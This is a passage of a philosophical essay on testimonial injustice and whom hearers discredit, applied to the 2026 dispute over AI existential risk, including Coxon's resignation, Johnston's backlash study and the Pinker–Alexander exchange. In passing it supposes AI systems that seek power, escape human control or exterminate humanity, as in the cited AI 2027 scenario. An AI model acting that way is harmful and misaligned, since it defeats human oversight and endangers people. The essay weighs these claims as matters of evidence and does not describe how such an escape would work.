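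Under the odds rule, this juror gives Robinson's word the right factor but starts from a prior that is far too low. Mayella Ewell seems to understand that such jurors would not believe Robinson did the work for nothing, so she testifies that she offered him a nickel.

Lowe thinks prejudice against speakers and prejudice against claims usually both come from ideology, which he defines as a system of ideas and attitudes about how society should be structured. An ideology may be true, but one that contains significant falsehoods about a group usually needs both kinds of prejudice to survive. If white people believed that black men were dangerous but trusted what black men said about themselves, that testimony would soon undermine the belief. The distrust is often selective, so an antisemite may trust a Jewish neighbour about gardening but not about Israel.

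Lowe therefore wants to criticise the ideologies themselves, and he takes the movement against American slavery as a model. Some white audiences refused to believe that Frederick Douglass had ever been a slave, and many doubted that their fellow Christians could be as cruel as former slaves reported. Abolitionists gradually made people more receptive, and by the 1850s the public took even a novel, *Uncle Tom's Cabin*, seriously as an indictment of slavery.

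The imagined juror shows that correcting attitudes to speakers can leave much of the injustice in place, but what hearers should do about the rest is less clear. Lowe only sketches how to criticise an ideology, and he recognises that people may keep reacting in the old way after they reject one. Hearers also have to know which ideologies are flawed. That is easy with slavery in hindsight, but in a live political dispute each side will say that the other's doubts are ideological, and may use this as an excuse not to answer them.

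Lowe and Anderson also seem to disagree about small errors. Lowe says that a hearer who believes a claim to degree 0.6 when he should believe it to degree 0.65 does the speaker no significant wrong. That may be true of one hearer, but a gap of the same size, repeated by ten hearers in a row, cost the second candidate nearly half her chance of the senior post.

### Why individual virtue still matters

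Institutions won't change unless somebody wants them to. Madva asks whether lasting racial justice in this area is possible unless many white Americans reconsider their doubts about what people of colour tell them. Christman thinks rules unconnected to people's own sense of fairness will often fail, and may even be illegitimate. He says affirmative action, for example, worked less well because many white people resented it and did not see its point. Anderson thinks the institutional and individual approaches are compatible, since institutional remedies can make it easier for individuals to be virtuous.

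Rules also depend on people to follow them. The police had a clear protocol for looking after victims of crime, but nobody applied it to Brooks. Fricker thinks one effective officer with the right kind of attention would have been enough to get him a hearing.

Procedures can be unfair in themselves, too. Fricker mentions minimum heights for some jobs, which exclude more people from ethnic groups that are shorter on average. Catala (2024), in *Epistemic Injustice or Epistemic Oppression?*, imagines a field whose top journals all share the kind of bias about methods that Fricker's referees had. A referee there could apply the journal's criteria scrupulously and still reject good work. *Designing for epistemic justice* (2023) examines programmes in which institutions commit to learning from people with less power, and warns that these may hinder justice instead of promoting it. Noticing such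 failures takes people who do more than follow the rules.

Most testimony is given where no procedure applies, as when Cal asks for directions in the street or Greenleaf talks to Marge, his son's fiancée. Integration might eventually produce fewer men like Cal and Greenleaf, but Elspeth and Marge need a fair hearing now.

Whether individuals can improve enough to remedy testimonial injustice is partly an empirical question. The philosopher Benjamin Sherman doubts it, because people who check their own judgments will usually think them correct. Madva replies with evidence that training can change people's habits. In one study, participants practised explaining other people's bad behaviour by their circumstances. For example, they might read that a black man had arrived at work an hour late, and choose whether to explain this by a power cut that reset his alarm or by irresponsibility. Afterwards,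 racial stereotypes came to mind less readily. In another study, young Hungarians played an online game for twenty minutes as a member of the Roma minority, and reported much less prejudice against Roma people at least a month later.

Madva wants the training studies repeated with larger samples. The Roma study did not test whether participants became more willing to believe what Roma people told them, and a change in reported attitudes doesn't guarantee that. Researchers also had to supply the training and the game, so these results are better evidence that people can become more virtuous with outside help than that they can correct themselves alone. This fits Madva's view that individual and institutional change depend on each other and that neither comes first.

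### Comparing instruction with changed procedure

An experiment with complaints panels could show how much each approach achieves. Researchers would teach some panels to watch for prejudice and correct it. They would give others a new procedure requiring members to ask every complainant the same questions and write down their reasons before voting. A third set would get both, and a fourth neither. All the panels would hear staged complaints that were identical except for the complainant's social group, and researchers would measure how much the panels' credibility judgments differed between social groups.

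If instruction closed most of the gap and the effect lasted a year, that would support Fricker's emphasis on the hearer. If the new procedure closed it while members' attitudes stayed the same, Anderson's case would be stronger. The procedure might also work only on panels that had received the instruction, as Madva and Christman's work suggests. Some of the staged complaints should be false, because a panel that believed everyone would show no gap but still be badly calibrated.

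Researchers could test Lowe's view by varying whether a complaint fits common beliefs about the complainant's group. Instructed panels might treat the group fairly on routine matters but still reject true claims that contradict those beliefs, even when someone outside the group makes them. In that case, correcting attitudes to speakers would not be enough.

Staged complaints could not test Anderson's point about markers, because the complainants would all sound equally educated. Researchers would have to compare real complaints from people in different groups who had similar schooling. If most of the gap between groups disappeared in that comparison, better schools would probably do more to close it than either instruction or new rules for panels.

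## Whether political or subcultural membership can attract identity prejudice

A complaints panel might learn to give men and women an equal hearing and still doubt a complainant because he belongs to an unpopular party. Maitra's Zara, who deletes articles by Tea Party supporters, seems to have a prejudice of this kind. In the dispute over AI, hearers may likewise discount what people say because they work for AI companies or belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good with their time and money. Unlike race and sex, these are memberships that people choose, partly because of their beliefs.

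### Case's communist defendant

Case (2020), in *Political Conviction and Epistemic Injustice*, argues that hearers can commit a testimonial injustice against a speaker because of the speaker's politics. He changes the trial in *To Kill a Mockingbird* so that Tom Robinson is a white member of the American Communist Party. The jurors regard communism as godless and evil. The evidence against Robinson is flimsy, but they are convinced that the communist must have done it. Case thinks they commit the same wrong as the jurors in the novel.

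White communists don't share black Americans' history of oppression, but Case argues that the original wrong doesn't depend on that history. Case offers another version of the story, set in an America where Africans arrived as ordinary immigrants and met only occasional bigotry. If racial prejudice led a jury there to convict Robinson, he would have no less to complain about. Fricker's definitions can also cover political prejudice. People often hold political prejudices despite the evidence because they have an emotional stake in them, and Fricker recognises that politics can be central to how others see a person.

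These examples show that the injustice is possible. Case cites an experiment as evidence that political bias distorts people's judgment of one another. Participants, who could earn money by sorting shapes well, undervalued the skill of people who disagreed with them about politics, even though politics was irrelevant to the task. In another experiment, about 80% of participants awarded a scholarship to the applicant who shared their party, often over one with better grades. That is weaker evidence about credibility, since they may simply have wanted to reward their own side.

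Case's more controversial claim is that conservatives and libertarians in universities are probably victims of this injustice. He cites a survey in which 37.5% of social and personality psychologists said that, if forced to choose, they would hire a liberal over an equally qualified conservative. Such surveys have low response rates (under 7% in a similar one of philosophers), and they measure whom academics would hire, not whom they believe. Case's evidence therefore makes prejudice in universities likely but is a weaker guide to how often it lowers anyone's credibility. He also thinks environmentalists may be treated the same way in the oil and mining industries, where most people are on the right.

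### Whether choice, power or belief makes a difference

People can leave a party, or keep quiet about belonging to it, more easily than they can hide their race. Case replies that people have about as much control over their religion as over their politics. The communist defendant could have resigned from the party, but he was entitled to a fair trial without doing so. Being able to leave may make the injustice easier to escape, but it doesn't entitle anyone to ignore the evidence.

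Another objection is that conservatives have plenty of power outside universities. This is a good reason to think academic prejudice harms them less than racism harms its victims. But Fricker's incidental injustices are also confined to one setting, and a scholar whose referees are prejudiced against her gets no help from politicians who share her views.

The hardest objection is that political membership consists partly of beliefs, and beliefs are evidence of judgment. One philosopher in the survey said that people who accept many conservative ideas tend to be bad philosophers. Case accepts this kind of reasoning for views such as Holocaust denial, which he calls comprehensively undermining because they are so irrational that anyone who holds one deserves much less trust on any controversial question. He denies that conservatism is like this, partly because conservatives and libertarians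 have made real contributions to scholarship. By that standard, neither warning about AI nor doubting the warnings is comprehensively undermining, since Hinton, Bengio and LeCun disagree about the danger and all helped create the field.

A less extreme commitment can still affect what someone says. Suppose two equally well-trained chemists test a river. Ines belongs to a campaign against the factory upstream, and Omar does not. If the river is polluted, Ines says so 95% of the time and Omar 80%. If it is clean, Ines still calls it polluted 50% of the time and Omar 10%. Otherwise they say it is clean. A hearer who starts at even odds should respond as follows.

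| Report | Confidence in the report if Ines makes it | Confidence in the report if Omar makes it |
|---|---|---|
| The river is polluted | 66% | 89% |
| The river is clean | 91% | 82% |

Ines's membership is a reason to trust her less when she agrees with the campaign and more when she contradicts it. A hearer who trusts her less no matter what she says needs another reason, such as evidence that she is a poor chemist.

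Hearers sometimes object to a conclusion more than to the person who reaches it. Case quotes the sociologist Arthur Sakamoto, who says that reviewers at a leading journal raised their standards for papers that found Asian Americans had reached economic parity with white Americans, and relaxed them for papers that found discrimination. This is one author's account of his own rejections, but if it is accurate, the reviewers would have treated a paper with the same conclusion no differently if someone else had written it.

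### Prejudice against what someone says

Lowe calls this content prejudice, an idea he takes partly from Davis (2021), whose *A Tale of Two Injustices* contrasts two medical cases. In one, a doctor refuses to believe a patient, Sammi, about her chronic pain, partly because of stereotypes about women and illness. In the other, a doctor, Preston, is telling colleagues what he learned at a conference about fibromyalgia, a condition that causes chronic pain, when one of them interrupts to say that such patients only want attention and that there is a reason it affects only women. Davis calls the injustice to Sammi identity-based and the injustice to Preston content-based.

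On Davis's account, people can come to associate a subject with a social group because of what they assume about who discusses it, whose interests it serves or how much intelligence it requires. The philosopher V. Denise James found that colleagues were less suspicious of her black feminist work when she called herself a pragmatist and linked it to John Dewey, a famous white philosopher. Hiding authors' names from referees would not solve this problem, because referees would still see what the paper is about.

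In *Content-Focused Epistemic Injustice*, Dembroff and Whitcomb (2019) describe a case with far worse consequences. In the 1980s, public health experts told the Reagan administration that HIV was an alarming threat that required immediate action. Officials rejected these warnings at least partly because they thought of HIV as "the gay disease" and saw research on it as support for gay people. The experts were mostly heterosexual white men, so prejudice against the speakers is unlikely to explain the officials' response.

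Such prejudice can also keep people from hearing a claim at all. When the historian Keith Thomas lectured on women's history at Oxford in the 1950s, about half a dozen students came, while several hundred attended his lectures on Aristotle, Hobbes and Rousseau. Dembroff and Whitcomb suppose that some students stayed away because they were prejudiced against the subject, though the students may also have chosen lectures with their exams in mind.

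Davis thinks Preston suffers a testimonial injustice because his colleague treats him as having nothing worth saying. Dembroff and Whitcomb distinguish the two kinds of injustice, since officials can reject a warning about HIV without insulting the expert who gives it. They think the main victims are gay people, whom the officials harmed by blocking knowledge that concerned them. A single rejection may do little, but many together can confine a group, as the wires of a cage confine a bird. They therefore limit their account to prejudice against oppressed groups.

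A warning that AI may kill everyone is not about an oppressed group, so it fits Davis's idea of association better than that account. A hearer might connect the subject with science-fiction fans, or assume that it serves the interests of AI companies, and reject the warning for that reason alone. He would then have a content prejudice, although it is unclear whom he would wrong. The prejudice could still matter, as the officials' response to HIV shows. They dismissed a public health warning because of the people they associated with it, and the disease killed tens of thousands of Americans.

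### When a claim sounds like science fiction

As Lowe accepts, finding a claim implausible is not unjust in itself, and "this sounds like science fiction" may be a clumsy way of saying that the claim has a low prior probability.

*Formalizing the "AI x-risk is unlikely because it is ridiculous" argument*, a post on the forum LessWrong, is an attempt to state this reaction in its strongest form. It argues that human prosperity has grown for about 12,000 years despite many disasters, and that clever theories often turn out to be wrong. It also argues that science fiction ideas are worse than the average idea people hear about, because a bad idea would probably not have reached them without appearing in a story.

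To see how much this last point proves, suppose that 100 of every 1,000 ideas about the future are sound, and that half of the sound ideas and half of the unsound ones appear in science fiction. Bob hears of an idea only if it is sound or has been in a story. He then hears of 500 ideas from science fiction, of which 50 are sound, and 50 other ideas, all of them sound. The science fiction ideas are sound 10% of the time, the same as ideas in general, but science fiction looks like a terrible source to Bob because every other idea he hears is sound. And if Bob would have heard of an idea without the stories, say from researchers who take it seriously, he learns nothing more from its appearance in fiction.

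One commenter replied that such rules of thumb help people decide whether to look into a subject, but that the arguments themselves should mostly replace them once someone has looked. This seems right. The philosopher John Hawthorne and his co-authors, writing in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, divide the case for an existential threat into two premises: that AI systems will become extremely powerful, and that they will destroy humanity if they do. Skeptics can be more specific by saying which premise they doubt and why, which gives their opponents an argument to answer.

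Hanania's *AI Doomerism as Science Fiction* uses the dismissive label, but it also gives eight arguments against the predictions of doom. Hanania assigns each argument a probability that he admits is arbitrary, and concludes that there is an 88% chance the predictions are wrong. Readers can dispute that figure. Eight independent arguments would reach 88% if each had only about a 23% chance of being right, but the combined probability would be lower if the arguments tended to be right or wrong together.

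Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, attributes bold claims about AI partly to vague theory and opportunism. If people would make these claims whether or not they were true, a hearer learns little from hearing them, so he should stay close to his prior belief rather than conclude that the claims are false. A strange claim may also lower his opinion of the speaker, but he should not treat that lower opinion as a further reason to reject the claim, because he would be counting the same doubt twice.

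Skeptics can suffer from content prejudice too. *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk* notes that their views have received little rigorous academic treatment, and reconstructs three of their arguments, including the argument that talk of extinction distracts from current problems. People who warn of AI risk and dismiss this argument as industry propaganda, like skeptics who dismiss warnings as science fiction, have not answered the claim they reject.

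### The label "conspiracy theorist"

Philosophers have argued for years about whether another dismissive label, "conspiracy theory", is fair. Coady (2021), in *Conspiracy theory as heresy*, compares the label to the medieval term "heresy", because people use it to stigmatise beliefs that conflict with official ones. He regards this as a testimonial injustice. One of his examples is Martha Mitchell, the wife of President Nixon's attorney general. When she accused White House officials of conspiracy, the White House portrayed her as mentally ill. Her husband was later convicted of conspiracy, among other crimes.

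Coady accepts that many conspiracy theories are false, but thinks the label "conspiracy theory" is the wrong reason to reject them. The hijackers conspired to carry out the attacks of 11 September 2001, so people who blame the American government are right that there was a conspiracy but wrong about who was in it.

Particularists agree with Coady that each conspiracy theory needs its own assessment, while generalists think such theories are suspect as a class. Dentith, Duetz and Tsapos (2024), in *Investigating conspiracy theories*, describe Watergate as a difficulty for generalists, because people once dismissed the now-official account as a mere conspiracy theory. Thorpe and Kallestrup, in *Genuine Generalism*, think the dispute in its usual form is merely verbal, since each side is right given what it means by the term. If "conspiracy theory" just means a theory about a conspiracy, applying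 the label doesn't identify a fault in anyone's reasoning. If it means a theory that people hold against the evidence, the hearer has to show that they do so before he can use the label.

The label "conspiracy theory" may do less damage than Coady fears. Four studies in Douglas, van Prooijen and Sutton (2021), *Is the label "conspiracy theory" a cause or a consequence of disbelief*, suggest that the label does not make claims less believable and that people apply it to claims they already find hard to believe, according to PsyPost's *Psychology study explores how labeling an idea a conspiracy theory* (2022). But a label can also stop people from listening. Husting and Orr (2007), in *Dangerous Machinery*, found that writers used "conspiracy theorist" to deflect questions about power and to attack the questioner's competence. The two findings are compatible, because a reader's opinion of a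 claim may stay the same while the person who made it loses the chance to argue for it.

Experts cannot answer everyone. "Sovereign citizens", for example, believe that maritime law has replaced ordinary law in the United States, and Brooks (2023), in *On the Origin of Conspiracy Theories*, thinks judges have no duty to engage with them as they expect. But he argues that when a critic raises what looks like a real anomaly and experts call him a crank instead of answering, onlookers gain a reason to doubt that the experts are pursuing the truth in good faith.

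### A working test for affiliation

A hearer who is inclined to discount someone for her affiliation can ask himself three questions:

- Does the membership predict how reliable people are on this very question?
- Would counter-evidence change his opinion of the speaker?
- Would he apply the same discount to an equally committed opponent?

The participants who sorted shapes would have failed on the first question, since a person's party doesn't affect how well they recognise shapes. The question is harder to answer for AI catastrophe, because nobody has a track record of predicting it. A hearer can look at how well a group's members have predicted other developments in AI, but that evidence is indirect and justifies only a cautious reduction in trust.

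A hearer can test his openness by asking what the speaker could do to regain his trust. If she could regain it only by agreeing with him, he is probably prejudiced.

Comparing her with an opponent helps to expose double standards like the one Sakamoto alleges, but it does not require hearers to trust both sides equally. A hearer has good reason to discount a flat-earther but not an equally committed geographer. That reason has to be more than the hearer's agreement with the geographer.

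A hearer who fails the test has judged badly, but whether he has wronged the speaker also depends on what he owed her. A journalist reporting on a dispute, like a juror, seems to owe speakers a fair assessment. Zara may not owe them one.

Suppose such a journalist interviews three people about a new AI model. Priya, an effective altruist, says it could contribute to a catastrophe. If members of her movement largely learned this view from one another, ten of them who hold it count for less than ten independent witnesses, so the journalist may fairly discount Priya's opinion. The journalist has much less reason to doubt Priya's account of an experiment that others can repeat. If Priya had said the model was safe, her membership would have made her more convincing, as Ines's did. The journalist should be equally wary of someone from a movement to speed up AI.

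Martin works for the company that built the model, and he says it is safe. He has a financial interest in saying so, but he also knows things that outsiders don't. The journalist should give his assurance less weight and ask to see the test results. If he had called the model dangerous, she might have suspected him of advertising its power. But she can dismiss him in both cases only if she thinks what he says doesn't depend on what he knows. She should also allow for the interests of a campaigner who earns his living by opposing the company.

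Helen, a literary scholar who writes critically about AI, says that fears of catastrophe come from old stories about rebellious machines. Her training makes her a good source on the history of the idea, but not on whether engineers can control the model. The journalist may discount Helen's opinion on control, provided she is just as wary of a novelist who is sure the stories will come true. If Helen then points out a mistake in the company's safety tests, the journalist shouldn't ignore it because Helen is a literary scholar, since an engineer can check it.

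## Who has been discredited in the AI risk dispute, and on what grounds

Priya, Martin and Helen are invented, but writers have dismissed real speakers for reasons much like those the journalist had to weigh. They have discounted warnings about AI because of the speaker's age, parties or employer, and doubts about those warnings because of the doubter's investments or supposed ignorance. Some of these grounds are evidence about a speaker's reliability, some are prejudice, and several mix the two.

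### Critics of present harms in 2023

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers of AI, and journalists around the world reported his warning. Some people asked why women who had left the company earlier had not been given the same hearing. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, lost her job in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models, though Google said she had resigned. A few months later Google dismissed her co-leader, Margaret Mitchell. Both had warned about harms that AI was already causing, such as biased decisions. When CNN asked Hinton about their cases, he said their concerns were not as existentially serious as his.

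Prejudice may well explain part of the difference in how the press treated Hinton and Gebru, since he is a white man and she is a black woman. But he was also the most famous researcher in the field, and his prediction was far more dramatic. To separate these causes, one would have to look at how the press treated men who warned of present harms and women who warned of extinction.

A hearer could believe both Gebru and Hinton, because a system can be biased now and dangerous later. They competed for attention, which is limited even if credibility is not. In his reply, Hinton ranked the dangers by how bad they would be and did not address whether Gebru was right. Gebru was the better source on bias in existing systems, so a journalist who asked Hinton about it instead would have given him a credibility excess.

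Gebru also questioned where the warnings of extinction came from. In 2023 she and the philosopher Émile Torres coined the acronym "TESCREAL" for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. In *P(doom)*, Mathur (2026) summarises their argument that these movements grew out of the same traditions and share assumptions that the public cannot see and their own members no longer notice.

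If that is right, agreement among members is weaker evidence, as it was in Priya's movement. The critique fits Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose forum LessWrong did much to create the rationalist movement, better than it fits Hinton, who spent his career on neural networks. It also does not show that any of the shared assumptions is false. The point about common sources is fair, but it is prejudice to stop listening to someone on hearing the label "TESCREAL".

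### Coxon's resignation and the backlash

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and explained why in seven posts on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from huge amounts of text. He wrote that the companies were "gambling with our lives" and that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he added that this was "not a marketing stunt" and that many executives who sounded sensible in the press were frightened in private.

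Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), replied that Coxon was correct. NDTV quotes him as saying there is a more than 10% chance that AI kills all humans within a decade. He thought the risk from present models was low but worried about a superintelligence that might emerge once AI began improving itself.

The posts had over 115 million views by the next day and 173 million by 25 September. According to Duncan (2026), in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, more than two dozen members of Congress said that something had to be done. The claims were old, and Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet when so many*, asks why they drew so much attention this time when so many earlier warnings had not. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, suggests that the posts may have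 been the last straw for a public already uneasy about AI.

Dismissals came from left and right within days. Elon Musk, who runs a rival AI company, called the affair a psy-op, an operation to manipulate the public. From the left, Stewartson (2026) wrote in *AI could kill all humans!* of "unrelenting psyops" by the chatbot industry. The Daily Wire, a conservative outlet, took Coxon's warning as a pitch for government regulation. On 16 September, an X account linked to the Department of War said the United States would never be "an effective altruist country", and around the same time President Trump called fears of an AI takeover "a HOAX".

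Other writers belittled Coxon's experience. Tenbarge (2026), in *I don’t believe AI will kill us all*, reported that he had been at Anthropic for about six weeks, or at most a few months. Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, said he had been there for four months, mentioned his age and put "AI researcher" in quotation marks.

How much the length of Coxon's time at Anthropic matters depends on which of his claims a reader is judging. A newcomer may misunderstand how the company makes decisions, so his short stay is a fair reason for caution when he calls it irresponsible. It matters less to his report of what AI researchers believe, because he had worked among them for three years and Hubinger publicly confirmed the report. Another two years at Anthropic would not have made him much of an authority on whether AI could kill everyone. The quotation marks give readers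 no reason to doubt him, since pretraining research is AI research and he did it for three years.

Coxon also told Axios, for its *Scoop* (2026) about his equity, that he had nothing to gain by raising Anthropic's value because he had left two months before any of his shares would have vested. Giving up that money is good evidence that he meant what he said, but much weaker evidence that he was right, because people also make sacrifices for mistaken beliefs.

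### Johnston's study of the backlash

Tyler Johnston tried to find out who was driving the attacks on people like Coxon. For *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston 2026), he used AI tools and keyword searches to collect over 10,000 posts from X and identify dozens of accounts that promoted the backlash. He then sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, which included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left", criticising METR (which evaluates AI models), and arguing that existing liability law makes new regulation unnecessary.

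All nine had been around for a long time, but each spiked straight after Coxon's resignation. Johnston thinks a later essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, which called for AI companies to pace their work, also contributed. Many of the busiest accounts had ties to the White House, the AI industry or political groups working for it. Johnston names the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Leading the Future, an advocacy group affiliated with the industry. He also found that commentators with no known industry ties posted heavily, as did a few on the left, such as Stewartson.

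Johnston collected posts by searching for the attacks, so his sample cannot show what share of all criticism came from people with industry ties. Critics who used other words or posted rarely would hardly appear in it. The spikes are also weak evidence of coordination, since people acting independently would have posted more about AI safety in a week when many people were discussing Coxon. Shared instructions or payments for particular posts would be better evidence. It would also help to run the same searches for attacks on skeptics and investigate who was behind them.

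The list of attacks also mixes insults with arguments. "Doomer cult" is an insult, but whether liability law is enough is a serious policy question, and an answer to it is not wrong just because an AI investor likes it.

Johnston also has a stake in the dispute. He founded the Midas Project, a watchdog group that campaigns for AI companies to take safety more seriously. Model Republic, the newsletter that published the study, is on the side that the backlash attacked and gains if readers distrust the critics. This is a reason to check his counts and categories, which other researchers can do because the posts were public. Johnston accepts that well-funded groups are also promoting the warnings and deserve skepticism, and he concludes that "the accusation fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets". This is a good answer to critics who think they can refute their opponents by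 pointing to who funds them, but it does not show how dangerous AI is.

### Pinker, Alexander and the charge of dishonour

The psychologist Steven Pinker has doubted warnings of AI catastrophe since at least his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario with an ending in which a superintelligent AI exterminates humanity. On 20 September 2026 Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate. He accused Pinker of saying, or boosting others who said, that people who warn about AI fear it only because they are male, that their "unconventional lifestyles" make them untrustworthy, and that people should laugh them out of the room.

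Pinker replied six days later in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (Pinker 2026), saying that the accusation puzzled him. He said he admired Alexander and had never called him names such as "paranoid", and he apologised for any inadvertent offence. He still thought most of the doom scenarios were preposterous, but he insisted that attacking an idea is not the same as attacking a person. He turned down the debate, saying that such events are a spectator sport.

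Pinker's distinction is sound, but it does not fully answer the charge, which was also about posts he had shared. A famous scholar who shares a personal attack lends it some of his credibility, even if he would never have written it himself. Pinker's record of posts would show whether he did this.

The complaint about maleness shows how easily criticism of an idea can become criticism of a person. In an earlier debate, Pinker objected to the assumption that an intelligent tool would develop an alpha male's lust for domination. That is an argument about machines, and people who warn about AI can answer it by explaining why a machine might seek power without any such lust. Someone who says instead that these people believe in the danger because they are men has made no claim about machines for them to answer. That critic would also need evidence that men worry more than equally well-informed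 women.

Alexander's response of 6 October, *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander 2026), was openly personal. He agreed that debates are a bad way to find the truth, but said he had wanted one because duels are illegal. He called Pinker's writing on AI "dishonorable" and imagined reading it aloud on stage and watching Pinker squirm.

Alexander also attacked Pinker's record, saying that in 2019, 2022 and 2023 Pinker had doubted further progress. In 2022 the two had disagreed about whether larger models would overcome failures such as being unable to add one trophy to two. Alexander expected them to, and GPT-4 did. In 2023 Pinker doubted that the technology would improve exponentially.

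Alexander's two attacks on Pinker deserve different treatment. A run of mistaken predictions is a fair reason to give less weight to Pinker's next prediction about what AI will be able to do. It is a much weaker reason to discount his view on whether a very capable AI would turn on people, because none of those predictions tested that. The charge of dishonour concerns how Pinker treated others. If he did pass on slurs, Alexander may be right to resent it, but that would not weaken Pinker's arguments.

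In an older passage, Alexander himself told readers who had "lost all respect" for Pinker over AI that respect was beside the point. He said they should treat Pinker as a black box that sometimes produces ideas, and evaluate the ideas. The passage is reproduced in *Steven Pinker*, Stafforini's page of quotations.

In November Pinker returned to the ideas in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), which quotes the extermination scene from *AI 2027* and gives Alexander's estimates of the chance of extinction, from one in five to one in three. Its first part is titled "Really? Really?", the question Alexander had wanted to ask Pinker on stage.

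### Group houses, parties and rituals

Some writers have openly argued against people who warn about AI risk by pointing to how they live. Greenwood (2026), in *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, imagines a country that puts drone safety in the hands of researchers who fear that superintelligent dogs will grow thumbs and attack humanity with drones. The researchers live in the same group houses as the drone companies' employees and go to the same drug-fuelled sex parties. Meanwhile, ordinary drones keep hitting passenger jets, and the experienced aviation experts are out of work.

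Duncan thinks readers cannot judge warnings about AI risk without knowing the subculture behind them. He describes a ceremony in December 2025 at which nearly five hundred people gathered in a Berkeley music hall to contemplate the possible end of humanity. A choir sang, the chandeliers went out one by one, and at the darkest moment the organiser told the audience, his voice breaking, that he didn't think they were going to make it.

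The parties and the choir don't make a prediction about AI less likely to be true, just as an aviation inspector's sex life is no reason to discount her report. But both writers also make the better point that the people who are supposed to check AI companies may be the friends, partners or housemates of the people who run them. An inspector who shared a house with an airline's chief engineer would have a conflict of interest even if nothing scandalous happened there.

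The ties are real evidence about reliability, but the details about sex and drugs add only ridicule. Greenwood's parable also depends on dogs with thumbs being absurd. The comparison works only if AI systems that escape human control are absurd in the same way, and whether they are is the question in dispute.

### Whether the warnings are marketing

Anthropic had been accused of "doom marketing" long before Coxon resigned. In June 2026, days after filing confidentially to go public, the company suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026), which put the company's value at $965 billion, noted that critics had long accused the company of hyping its products as so good that they were bad.

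Richard Seymour argues in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that insiders who warn of extinction really mean that their own work is supremely important and needs unprecedented investment. Lennard's *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (2026) argues that the choice between apocalypse and redemption draws attention away from data centres and military AI while executives get rich. Serazio's *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) makes the more modest claim that a warning can also be a sales pitch.

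Ball is more interested in why people believe the warnings than in the motives behind them. He complains that journalists hardly examined where Coxon's and Hubinger's claims came from, because they assumed that the people who make a technology know best. He thinks the industry has been able to set the terms of the debate because it spent years cultivating a myth of super-smart men who build things nobody else can understand. This is a charge of credibility excess, and a reasonable one, since skill at training language models does not make someone an expert on the future of humanity. Ball is less fair when he calls Coxon and Hubinger "mere foot soldiers", and he admits that nobody could say this of Hinton, who agrees with them.

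In *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?* (Talking Points Memo, October 2026), Josh Marshall finds it bizarre that the industry calls AI essential and inevitable while saying it may well exterminate everyone. He points out that rationalists, effective altruists and longtermists are everywhere among both the people developing AI and those warning about it.

Alexander answered the marketing theory in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander 2026), arguing that experts outside the companies are just as worried. He cites a survey of mostly academic AI researchers, as well as Hinton and Bengio. Several other people who have warned about AI risk gave up money to speak. Daniel Kokotajlo, for example, left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in equity.

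Alexander also shows that Amodei was worried before he had anything to sell. In October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, Amodei debated the danger of superintelligence with Yudkowsky and others, according to a record of their strategy discussion. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he said on a podcast that he feared an arms race in which companies would neglect safety. He hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of AI laboratories to prevent such a race. Hedley recalled that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how they could raise more money.

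This refutes Seymour's claim about what the insiders really mean, at least for Amodei, who could not have been advertising Anthropic in 2013. It does not refute Serazio's claim, because a sincere warning can also help sales. Nor does it refute Marshall's, since it shows that Amodei and Yudkowsky were already discussing the danger together in 2013. Some of the experts Alexander counts as independent belong to the same circle, and Hinton had only just left Google. Bengio and the academics in the survey are better evidence against the marketing theory.

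Invented figures can show how much a sales motive should matter. Suppose a listener thinks executives would warn of extinction 90% of the time if the danger were real and 60% of the time if it were not. Their warning then multiplies his odds that the danger is real by only 1.5. If he puts the rates at 60% and 10% for a researcher with nothing to sell, the researcher's warning multiplies those odds by 6. Even proof that the executives' warnings were pure marketing would only lower their factor to 1. Their warning would then leave his odds unchanged, so the proof would not be evidence that AI is safe.

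Private statements would be a better test than public ones. If the warnings were only marketing, executives should sound more alarmed in public than among colleagues. Coxon reported the opposite, and the story about Hedley fits his report. Internal messages, such as those released in lawsuits, could confirm or refute his report. Some critics, though, seem ready to count anything as confirmation of the marketing theory. *I Agree With Jacob*, a blog post by paddo (2026), quotes Amodei as agreeing with Coxon "much more than I disagree". A believer in the marketing theory can call this agreement part of the campaign, but could also have called a denial a cover-up.

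### Whether the warnings are a bid for favourable regulation

Another version of the charge is that AI companies want regulation because it would hurt their competitors, which economists call regulatory capture. Vice President JD Vance suggested this in Paris in February 2025, and David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became the White House's AI czar, accused a "doomer industrial complex" of a capture strategy "based on fearmongering". Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports both statements, and its author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.

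Dossier's *The Federal AI Moat* argues that mandatory safety audits cost roughly the same whatever a company's size, so Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could pay for them easily while a team of seven engineers could not. Dossier also objects that Anthropic was paying one of two writers who had argued for such audits in the *New York Times*.

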